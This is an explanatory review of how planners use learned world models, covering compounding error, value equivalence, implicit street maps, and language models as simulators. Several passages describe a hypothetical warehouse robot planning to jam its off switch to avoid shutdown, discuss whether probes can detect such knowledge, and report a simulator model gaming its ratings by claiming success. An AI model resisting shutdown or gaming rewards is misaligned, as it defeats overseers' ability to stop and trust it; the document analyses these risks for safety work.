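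The weak part was the score, distance to the target, which is a poor substitute for a value function when progress requires a detour. For example, a gripper may have to move away from an object's destination to get into position to grasp the object. If the rollout ends before the detour reduces the distance, a good sequence can score no better than a random one, or even worse. On the drawer-closing task, with five-step rollouts and a target twenty steps away, an average of about 75 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's. With twenty-step rollouts, none did. More search did not compensate for the poor score. On three tasks where the planner had failed all 60 episodes, it failed them all again with ten times as many candidate sequences.

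Model errors did matter once the rollout was long enough to reach the target. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the rollout from five steps to twenty raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model, and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. The planner using the simulator measured distance between physical positions instead of encoded images, which may be why it did worse than the learned model with short rollouts. This difference in scoring also makes it hard to say how much of the gap at twenty steps came from prediction errors. The results do not cover systems with a learned value function, such as TD-MPC2.

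### Completing whole tasks

Ranking an expert's actions is easier than finding good ones, so Alrasheed and colleagues also tested whether the planner could complete the sixteen tasks. They ran twenty episodes of each task with V-JEPA 2.1.

| Target | New observations | Rollout | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | None after the start | 5 steps | 23% |
| Image of the finished task | None after the start | 30 steps, six times the computation | 36% |
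| Image of the finished task | After every step | 5 steps | 30% |
| Image of the finished task | After every step | 30 steps, same computation as for 5 | 47% |
| Image of the finished task | After every step | 30 steps, six times the computation | 52% |
| Expert's state about five steps ahead | After every step | 5 steps | 76% |

Observing and replanning added 16 points when the rollout could reach the goal, but only 7 when rollouts were short, because the planner then knew its current state but not which way to go. Nearby subgoals helped most and required no improvement in the model, but they came from an expert who had already solved the same episode. The model still contributed, since an untrained predictor given the same kind of subgoals in an earlier comparison succeeded in less than 1% of episodes.

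A policy prior also helped. When a separate policy proposed eight action sequences and the model chose among them, success rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. This experiment also used expert subgoals. On four tasks with new objects or movements, where the policy rarely proposed anything useful, success rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%.

### Errors that change decisions

The larger predictor made better predictions but didn't extend the range. One reason may be that much of a model's error concerns things that don't affect the choice of action. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers described each state. Six mattered for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it had the key, and the other six described distractions, such as a randomly moving object.

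Wang and colleagues added noise to a perfect model and controlled which numbers it affected. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error over ten steps, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded in 97% of episodes with the first, whose noise affected only the distractions, and in 37% with the second, whose noise mostly affected the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers, but only −0.25 with total error.

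Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A planner using a model with noise on the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original task, but only 82% of the time in this one. Testing a model on one task therefore does not establish that it is accurate enough for another.

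Most of the 55 models were artificial, and the measure did not reliably rank the seven that learned from data. One model learned only the relevant numbers and had the lowest error on them, but its planner succeeded in 4% of episodes because its rollouts drifted into states unlike those in its training data. Another was trained on random behaviour, which rarely includes picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for carrying the key, where anything below 0.5 counts as not carrying it. Its average error was low, but every simulated route through the door failed and the planner never succeeded. The small warehouse model, which leaves out the supervisor, has the same weakness.

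Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, divided the error differently, into error common to all the action sequences they tried and error in predicting the differences between their outcomes. They repeatedly started a simulation from the same state, tried many sequences and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones.

When a model makes the same error for every action, the planner often still picks the best action, but not always. Suppose two actions really move an object to 0 cm and 2 cm. Model A predicts 5 cm and 7 cm, so its mean squared error is 25, while model B predicts 1 cm for both, so its mean squared error is 1. If the goal is at 20 cm, model A leads to the better action, and model B gives no reason to prefer either. If the goal is at 4 cm, model A leads to the worse action, because it predicts that the first action will end 1 cm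 from the goal and the second 3 cm away.

Min and colleagues found that the prediction error shared across actions was larger than the error in the differences between actions in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with another model, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks, so engineers cannot assume that one kind of error always matters more.

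The same work shows that prediction can still be the main limit. On a task with a jointed arm, the planner's scores correlated at 0.46 with the true distances to the goal. Replacing the predicted outcomes with encoded images of the real ones raised the correlation to 0.98. On a task with a cube, the scores were almost useless even with the real outcomes, so a better predictor could not have helped there.

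Low prediction error can even be a sign of a bad model. Min and colleagues removed a part of one model's training that stops the encoder from giving every image nearly the same list of numbers. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, because a list that hardly changes is easy to predict, but planning got worse on every task. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a milder case among three versions of a model for navigating between two rooms. The two with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions at the longer horizon. The versions also differed in how much history they took as input, so accuracy may not have been the cause.

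### Stability over very long rollouts

Some learned models stay stable over very long rollouts. In *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, Du and Chen (2026) designed a model whose imagined states keep the same overall distribution however long the rollout is. They trained it three times on each of twelve simulated control tasks, and every rollout remained stable for 100,000 steps. Four other designs each had some rollouts that failed by producing impossible or extremely large numbers.

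Du and Chen's guarantee is like a climate simulation's ability to produce realistic winters for a century without predicting the weather on a given day. It does not mean that the model can plan 100,000 steps ahead. One of the less stable designs made more accurate predictions ten steps ahead. In a test with a simulated oscillator, planning with the stable model came close to the best possible result over short periods, but over 500 steps its average excess cost was 0.242, compared with 0.001 for a simpler model without the guarantee.

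Other researchers aim for accuracy only as far ahead as a controller needs. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of a four-rotor drone entirely in simulation and report that it controlled a real drone outdoors. They argue that compounding error is intrinsic to models that predict the drone's full state step by step. Their model instead predicts a compact summary of recent states and learns to keep it accurate over a whole rollout, but it still takes its own predictions as input, so errors can accumulate. The controller also replans constantly, so a successful flight does not require accurate predictions of the whole route.

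### Plans written by language models

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and reads the result of each one. It usually writes its plan as text instead of searching through rollouts, but it still has to anticipate what its actions will do. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,209 cases in 22 subject areas. In some cases, the model had to write a complete plan before acting. In others, it received a record of the actions so far and their results, and had to choose the next one to three actions. Another language model judged the answers.

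| Model | Correct complete plans | Correct next actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.7% | 49.6% |

All twelve models did worse on complete plans, and the difference remained when Sun and colleagues compared the two settings on the same 300 underlying cases. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. None of the models is newer than 2025, so current models may do better.

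Every model's correctness fell steadily as the number of actions it had to choose in advance rose from one to three. This could happen even if its predictions stayed equally accurate. If a model chooses correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get three actions in a row right only 51% of the time. An agent that observes each result before choosing again has a chance to correct its mistakes.

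Some failures also had little to do with missing knowledge. The largest InternVL3.5 model wrote correct complete plans in 22% of a sample of cases. This rose to 51% after the model reviewed its own plans using a list of common types of error. The list contained no information about the subject of the task. Better use of the same knowledge can therefore extend a plan, much as better search can.

Long tasks can still be hard when agents get feedback. The agents in *PlanBench-XL* (2026) worked with a very large collection of tools and could observe the results as they went. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 77% of cases and took about 20 turns on average. Most of the others succeeded in fewer than 60%, and two small models never succeeded.

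### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports much longer horizons, but they measure task length, not how far ahead a model can guide a plan. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog review of METR's original study, explains that METR averaged the times of the people who succeeded. The models had no time limit and failed only by submitting a wrong answer.

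According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR cautioned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

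A model can have a time horizon of 16 hours without predicting 16 hours of events before it acts. *The Horizon Gap* surveys language-model agents on long tasks and distinguishes the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once, and what it retains between steps. A planning horizon is different from all three. An agent that repairs a large program may run the tests, read an error message, change a line and run the tests again, hundreds of times. It only needs to choose a sensible next step each time, without predicting the hundredth message before it makes the first change. It can also use the failing tests to decide what to fix next, much as the robot used the expert's subgoals.

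### Whether compounding error keeps an agent short-sighted

Engineers cannot rely on compounding error to keep an agent from pursuing distant outcomes. An agent that completes a 16-hour software task reaches a distant outcome by taking short steps and observing often. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments, the plannable range depended largely on rollout length, which anyone running the planner can change.

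Subgoals extend the agent's reach further. The robot needed an expert to supply them, but a language model can write its own. The plan "Ask the manager for permission, wait for the reply, then change the rota" has three steps however long the reply takes. It leaves out nearly everything that will happen between those steps, so the agent makes few predictions and errors have little chance to build up. The plan may still be wrong, but the agent can rewrite it when the reply arrives.

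Compounding error offers more protection when an agent cannot correct its plan later. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner, given expert subgoals and tested on variants of its training tasks, succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to ten steps between observations, but failed with 25. METR's results are weaker evidence about such situations, because software tasks usually give quick feedback and let the agent undo its mistakes.

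An agent also cannot correct for being switched off, because it gets no later observation from which to replan. The warehouse robot therefore has to jam its switch beforehand. But to plan this, it only needs to predict roughly that it will stop after the first parcel unless it jams the switch. It doesn't need to forecast each movement in between accurately, so this could work even if its detailed rollouts were useless after ten steps.

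## What a model trained for one task leaves out

What a world model leaves out depends on what its training requires it to predict. A model trained for a single task, such as delivering parcels, may therefore still include subjects such as the robot's off switch, even if the task does not need them.

### When two models count as the same

MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for models of this kind. When a planner evaluates a policy, it repeatedly computes the expected value of

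r + γv(s′),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount for one step of delay, and v is some function that scores states. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they always give the same answer to this calculation. The larger the set, the fewer models qualify. With ten states and two actions, a model has 180 independent probabilities. Matching the real environment on two suitably different policies and five functions leaves at most 100 of them free, and matching it on ten functions leaves only the true model.

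A small network cannot represent everything, so it may do better to use its capacity for what affects values. Grimm and colleagues proved that engineers who train a limited model to predict the next state can miss another model of the same size that would give exactly the right values.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) simplified the definition. A model qualifies if, for each policy in the chosen set, it gives every state the same value as the real environment. For example, suppose the warehouse robot has one parcel to deliver for a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The robot is either in the middle cell or beside the door, and its camera shows an office window that stays either lit or dark, which makes four states. If the robot's policy is to go to the door and push, the window doesn't affect the value. A model can therefore merge each lit state with its dark counterpart,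 even though the camera images differ. A model that kept the window and wrongly predicted that the light flickers at every step would also qualify.

Now suppose there are two parcels, and a lit window means the supervisor is in and will switch the robot off after the first parcel.

| State | Value with one parcel | Value with two parcels and the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Middle cell, window lit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
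| Middle cell, window dark | 0.9 | 1.71 |
| Beside the door, window lit | 1 | 1 |
| Beside the door, window dark | 1 | 1.9 |

The lit and dark states now have different values, so the model has to keep them apart.

What the model must include also depends on which policies it has to value correctly. If one of them is to move only when the window is lit, the model needs the window even with one parcel. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model with the right values for every deterministic policy always leads to an optimal plan, although it may ignore much of the environment. If one policy is left out, the guarantee can fail, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

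### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error in these values. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate the values are in practice. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total from the real environment.

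When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero for short sequences. They grew steadily up to the five or ten steps the model had trained on, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data. The researchers then tried every sequence of four actions, or eight for the pole. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. An agent's early model was also inaccurate for the better policies the agent learned later. This effect was clear for the pole and the spacecraft and weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only five steps. With such errors, a planner's search can find an improvement and fail to recognise it.

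To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues replaced the learned value function with random playouts inside the model, then ran the search with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, the search failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout, and it did much worse on the pole task than the same search with the real environment. With the prior, the search did better than the prior alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by less than it would have with a perfect model. In Breakout, it did no better than the prior alone.

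The policy prior saves computation and keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the pole task, the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the prior guided the search. The prior also steers the search away from unfamiliar positions, where Hamrick and colleagues found that value estimates were unreliable.

He and colleagues caution that these results may not apply to models with other training objectives. They suspect a model also trained to reproduce its observations might generalise better when data are scarce.

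### Street maps learned from taxi routes

Sequence prediction also determines which distinctions a model needs, though it involves no reward. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each network learned to predict the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, without ever receiving a map. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

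By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the streets. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. A linear probe, a simple readout trained on a network's internal activity, identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

However, legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four variant with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

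The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward routes. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers.

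The shortest-route network handled detours much worse than the random-walk network. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's choices, its success rate fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced half, its success rate fell to zero, while the random-walk network still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned the law behind the orbits, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its outputs.

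Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formula search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, so the search was probably not at fault.

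Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks further to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. Predicting moves had not required the networks to tell such boards apart, much as the one-parcel task did not require the robot's model to tell a lit window from a dark one.

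### A map that earlier tests had missed

Work from 2026 complicates both findings. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. The 2025 study sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating.

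The networks learned different things depending on how many previous positions they were given. Those given 100 encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Those given only the last two encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks given 100 positions also made better predictions, so an engineer who selected for predictive accuracy would have unintentionally chosen the poorer representation of force.

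Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi network trained on random walks and found a detailed map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. In 89% of cases, they could also recover where a street leads. To check whether the network used this information, they edited its activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position more than half the time.

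The network's mistakes came largely from losing track of which intersection it was at. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. The pattern for the current intersection weakens, and others interfere with it, when the network is late in a route but still far from the destination. This situation hardly ever occurred in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for consistent continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

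In the networks trained on shortest routes, only 13% of intersections met the same 90% standard, or 17% with randomly altered street lengths. The training objective also makes a difference. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a continuation score of 0.71 for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports an improvement from predicting several turns at once.

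### Whether narrow training confines a planner

These sequence models choose turns or moves without searching, but a planner's model could learn from similar data and omit the same things. To some extent, these omissions help confine a planner. The shortest-route network could not reroute a taxi. A MuZero model trained on Go cannot predict what happens to an off switch, and its outputs concern only the rewards and moves of Go.

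The same narrowness makes a model unreliable at its own task when conditions change. Taxis often encounter closed streets, and a delivery robot will encounter blocked aisles, where its planner may act confidently on wrong predictions. More varied training data would help, but in Manhattan the network trained on varied data both coped with detours and had the most complete map. Engineers who broaden a robot's training to make it dependable around people may therefore give it the knowledge they hoped to leave out.

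Training for reward may also discard information that a safety engineer would keep. In the two-parcel example, the model has to track the office window because the robot loses a parcel when the supervisor is present. But if the robot can run over her foot without slowing the delivery, the model may treat her being hurt and her being unhurt as the same state. Training for reward thus tends to preserve information about anyone who can interrupt the task, if interruptions occur in the training data, but it may drop information about harms that don't reduce the robot's reward.

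### What inspection can show

Engineers could instead examine a trained model for the knowledge they want it to lack, but they could miss knowledge that is there. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded from the taxi network's behaviour that it was very far from recovering the true street map, although their own probe identified the taxi's position 99% of the time. Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues found the map in the same network.

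A model may have knowledge that a particular test fails to find, because the knowledge is in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Liu and colleagues add that anyone using a probe has to know in advance what to look for. An engineer might probe the warehouse robot's model for an off switch and find nothing, even though the model predicts the effects of jamming the switch well enough for the robot to plan to jam it.

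Probes may also wrongly indicate a sound world model, as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns. For instance, a sufficiently flexible probe could calculate gravity from a network that stores only masses and positions. Edits like those to the taxi's position give stronger evidence because they show that the network uses what the probe found. However, they cannot show that a representation is absent, since an engineer can only edit one that somebody has already located.

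Comparing models gives some evidence of what one of them lacks. The method that located 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network located only 13% in the shortest-route network. Since the method works on the first network, the second probably has a worse map. But the 2024 probe of the shortest-route network identified its current intersection 91% of the time. The 13% is a share of intersections, while the 91% is an average over positions on routes, which busy intersections could dominate. An engineer who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how much of Manhattan the network had learned.

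## What happens when the planner is given a broadly trained model

A network trained on taxi routes can contain a map of Manhattan and little else, but a language model trained on internet text can predict something about almost any subject. If the world model determines which subjects a planner can handle, replacing a narrow model with a language model should let the same search work on many subjects.

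### Tree search with a language model as the simulator

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) combined Monte Carlo tree search with LLaMA-33B, a language model from Meta. The method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), uses one prompt to get the model to suggest actions in the current state, and another to get it to describe the state each action would lead to. The algorithm then searches through these states as it would through positions in a board game.

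RAP handles three kinds of problem without retraining the model. In Blocksworld, a state is a description of the stacks and an action moves a block. In a maths problem, a state is the list of quantities calculated so far, an action is a smaller question, and the model produces the next state by answering it. In a logic problem, a state is a fact and an action chooses a rule to apply to it. The model also supplies most of the rewards, including the probability it gives to an action and the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct.

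In Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues compared RAP with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes its plan step by step without searching.

| Method | 2-step problems solved | 4-step problems solved | 6-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

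RAP's world model uses the same LLaMA-33B weights as ordinary prompting, so the model could already predict the effects of moving blocks. It lacked a procedure that used those predictions to compare plans. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the failures of ordinary prompting to the lack of an internal world model.

Unlike the chain-of-thought version, RAP also had a program that listed the legal moves in each state and a hand-written reward that counted how many of the goal's conditions were met. Search added less in maths. RAP raised accuracy from 29.4% to 48.6% with ten rounds of search, but taking the most common answer from ten sampled chains of thought gave 46.8%. Combining the answers from RAP's own search paths raised its accuracy to 51.6%.

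### Imagining a click before making it

Tree search is hard to use on real websites because the agent has to back up to try another branch, and it can't undo some actions, such as placing an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed WebDreamer, which predicts the results of actions before taking one. A language model suggests several actions, removes those that look irrelevant, and describes how the page would change after each of the others. It then rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent carries out the action with the highest average rating, reads the real page and starts again, which makes WebDreamer a form of MPC.

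In one example, an agent shopping for a disk considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box. The imagined visit to "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks that link.

Gu and colleagues tried several world models within this procedure, which comes close to varying the model while holding the search fixed. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the scoring. The Qwen2-VL models are general models for text and images, and Dreamer-7B is the smaller one, trained further on 3.1 million interactions with web pages.

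| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the agent acts immediately | 17.6% | 26% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0% | 31% | 18.3% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37% | 25.0% |

Imagining outcomes helped on all three benchmarks with GPT-4o, but on only one with the weakest model. The benchmarks have between 100 and 233 tasks, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but the pattern supports the claim that the model limits the planner. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and scored the actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared.

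VisualWebArena runs on private copies of websites that researchers can reset, which makes an ordinary tree search possible. The tree search succeeded in 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but took four to five times as long.

The broad model let WebDreamer plan on many websites, including the 136 real ones covered by the Online-Mind2Web tasks, but planning worked best when it looked only one action ahead. Looking two or three actions ahead worked less well, though still better than not looking ahead at all. In longer rollouts, the model tended to propose useful-sounding actions that were not available on the page it had just imagined. This made all the imagined futures look fairly good, so the planner had less basis for choosing between them.

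### A language model trained to predict environments

GPT-4o and LLaMA-33B were general-purpose models that researchers used as simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models specifically to predict how environments respond to an agent. The models cover seven kinds of environment: external software tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. They represent screens as structured text instead of images.

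Training had three stages. The models first learned from records of agents' actions and the real responses, along with texts on law, medicine, finance, cybersecurity and industrial control. The project collected more than 10 million interaction records. The models then trained on about 7,000 examples that included written reasoning before each prediction. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions, with 90% of the weight on another language model's ratings and 10% on automatic checks.

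During training, the model began adding phrases to its predictions saying that an operation had succeeded, which raised its ratings without making the predictions more accurate. Zuo and colleagues reduced this with the automatic checks and stricter grading. A planner that relied on a simulator with this flaw might choose bad plans because the simulator would report success too often.

Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy by collecting 2,170 real responses from the seven kinds of environment and having GPT-5.2 compare the predictions with them. The scores range from 0 to 100 and cover format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness.

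| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, before this training | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before this training | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 |

The special training helped, especially for the smaller model. But the best general-purpose models scored almost as high as the larger Qwen-AgentWorld, and newer ones may do better. An agent built on a strong general-purpose model can therefore use that same model to predict many kinds of software environment, without a dedicated world model. Web search was the hardest environment, with a top score of 37.8, because predicting search results requires many specific, changing facts.

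### Robots that plan with models trained on video

Internet video shows how objects move but usually doesn't record the commands that moved them, and a robot's planner needs both. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict an encoded version of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network to predict how the encoded image changes when a robot arm moves. This second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts, with no labels for tasks or success.

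The planner receives a picture of the goal and uses the sampling form of MPC to find movements whose predicted result resembles that picture. Assran and colleagues ran the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 cm of its goal. It could also pick up objects and place them elsewhere, but only after the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Alrasheed and colleagues later found that models built on this family of encoders could guide a plan over only five to ten control steps without such help.

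Predicting encoded images also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with this model takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates video.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) used an updated version of the encoder and far more robot data, about 6,700 hours with recorded actions from 12 types of robot. Its prediction networks had from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The planner received only a picture of the finished task, and on a real arm its success at grasping, lifting and placing objects rose with the size of the network. With networks of at least 2 billion parameters, the planner kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while with smaller ones it often opened the gripper and dropped the object. In a simulated kitchen, the planner could solve object-handling tasks only with the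 networks of at least 2 billion parameters that were trained with the most computation.

This seems to conflict with Alrasheed and colleagues' finding that a predictor 81 times as large did not extend the plannable range. But Zholus and colleagues used much more varied robot data and measured completed tasks instead of how well a model ranked an expert's actions. Their training data also included other recordings from the same kitchen simulator and the same type of arm, so the test settings were not entirely new.

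RoboJEPA used the same encoder at every size, so its improvement with size did not come from more internet video. The choice of encoder still mattered. Early in the project, larger prediction networks reliably improved results with the updated encoder but not with the original V-JEPA 2.

Developers also train agents inside learned models. Zuo and colleagues note that Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, trains its agents entirely this way. They describe Google DeepMind's Genie 3 as one of several video-based models that provide interactive simulations of physical environments. An agent trained in a learned model can later act from its policy without searching, but its reach still depends on the breadth of that model.

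### Why developers broaden their models

The Shanghai team argues that developers have little choice but to start with other data, because robots will not produce data on the scale of the internet in the foreseeable future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends starting with web video and narrowing to a small set of recordings of the robot's own task. Assran and colleagues' two stages follow this pattern.

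Increasing V-JEPA 2's training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy at recognising actions and objects by only 1 percentage point. In a separate comparison, training on suitable clips selected from a large YouTube collection raised accuracy by 1.4 points over training on the unfiltered collection. Neither test measured planning, so extra video could help a robot more or less than these results suggest.

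Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million interactions from across the web, which raised the success rate of WebDreamer, a web agent, by 4.7 points on VisualWebArena. Adding 25,000 interactions from each of the three test sites raised it by another 1.3 points, with most of the gain on the classified-advertisements site and none on the copy of Reddit. The broad training helped more, but it used about forty times as much data. After both kinds of training, the small model did about as well as GPT-4o on these sites, so a developer who needs an agent for only a few websites might not need a larger general model.

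Zuo and colleagues found that training on one subject can improve predictions about others. They applied only the last stage of training, using only terminal data, to a general language model. Its accuracy on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. It also rose by 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on external tools. They attribute these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. Part of the gain may instead come from learning what a prediction task requires, since the improvements appeared within the first ten training steps.

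The strongest incentive may be that learning to predict makes an agent better at acting. Zuo and colleagues trained a language model, without tools, to predict an environment's next response, then tested it as an agent on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, share of facts found | 33.4 | 46.2 |
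| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | 62.3 | 71.3 |

Scores rose by 9 to 11 points on the last three benchmarks, which test kinds of task that were absent from the prediction training. These are large gains for a company selling agents. Zuo and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and others (2026), who roughly doubled an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by having it predict terminal output while it learned to act.

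None of these comparisons includes an agent trained from scratch on one narrow subject. Even Dreamer-7B began as a broadly trained model. The results therefore show what more breadth, or more practice at prediction, adds to an already broad model, but not how much performance would be lost by avoiding broad training altogether. A developer would need to know that before trying to confine an agent by keeping its training narrow.

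### When the planner and the model share weights

In AlphaZero, the rules of chess are a separate program, and an engineer can replace them without changing the search. RAP's search is also ordinary code, but LLaMA-33B proposes the actions, predicts their results and, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out, computes the rewards. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) had already described RAP as using a language model as both the agent and its world model.

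Zhu explains why one model can do both. Let h be the history so far, a an action and o′ the next observation. The probability of seeing a followed by o′ is

p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a).

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second is a world model. A language model gets training in both from millions of accounts of what people did and what happened next. The same weights provide both, and the prompt determines which one is used. For example, the model produces an action when prompted with "What should the robot do next?" and a prediction when prompted with "What happens if the robot jams the switch?"

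Many language-model agents have no external search program. The model considers possible actions in its written reasoning, predicts some of their results and chooses an action. In an example Zuo and colleagues give from Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages. Before the prediction training, the agent predicted that new routing rules would solve the problem, tried several variations and ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before consulting any routing rules. It added the addresses to the list of known recipients and passed all the tests. Across the benchmark, the share of predictions that matched the real response rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

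Zuo and colleagues call this the unified design and compare it with a separated one, where one language model simulates the environment and another learns to act in it. In one test of the separated design, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld simulated 4,000 environments of a kind it hadn't been trained on, with tasks such as scheduling and sorting email. Practising in them raised the agent's score on QwenClawBench from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the score was 47.8.

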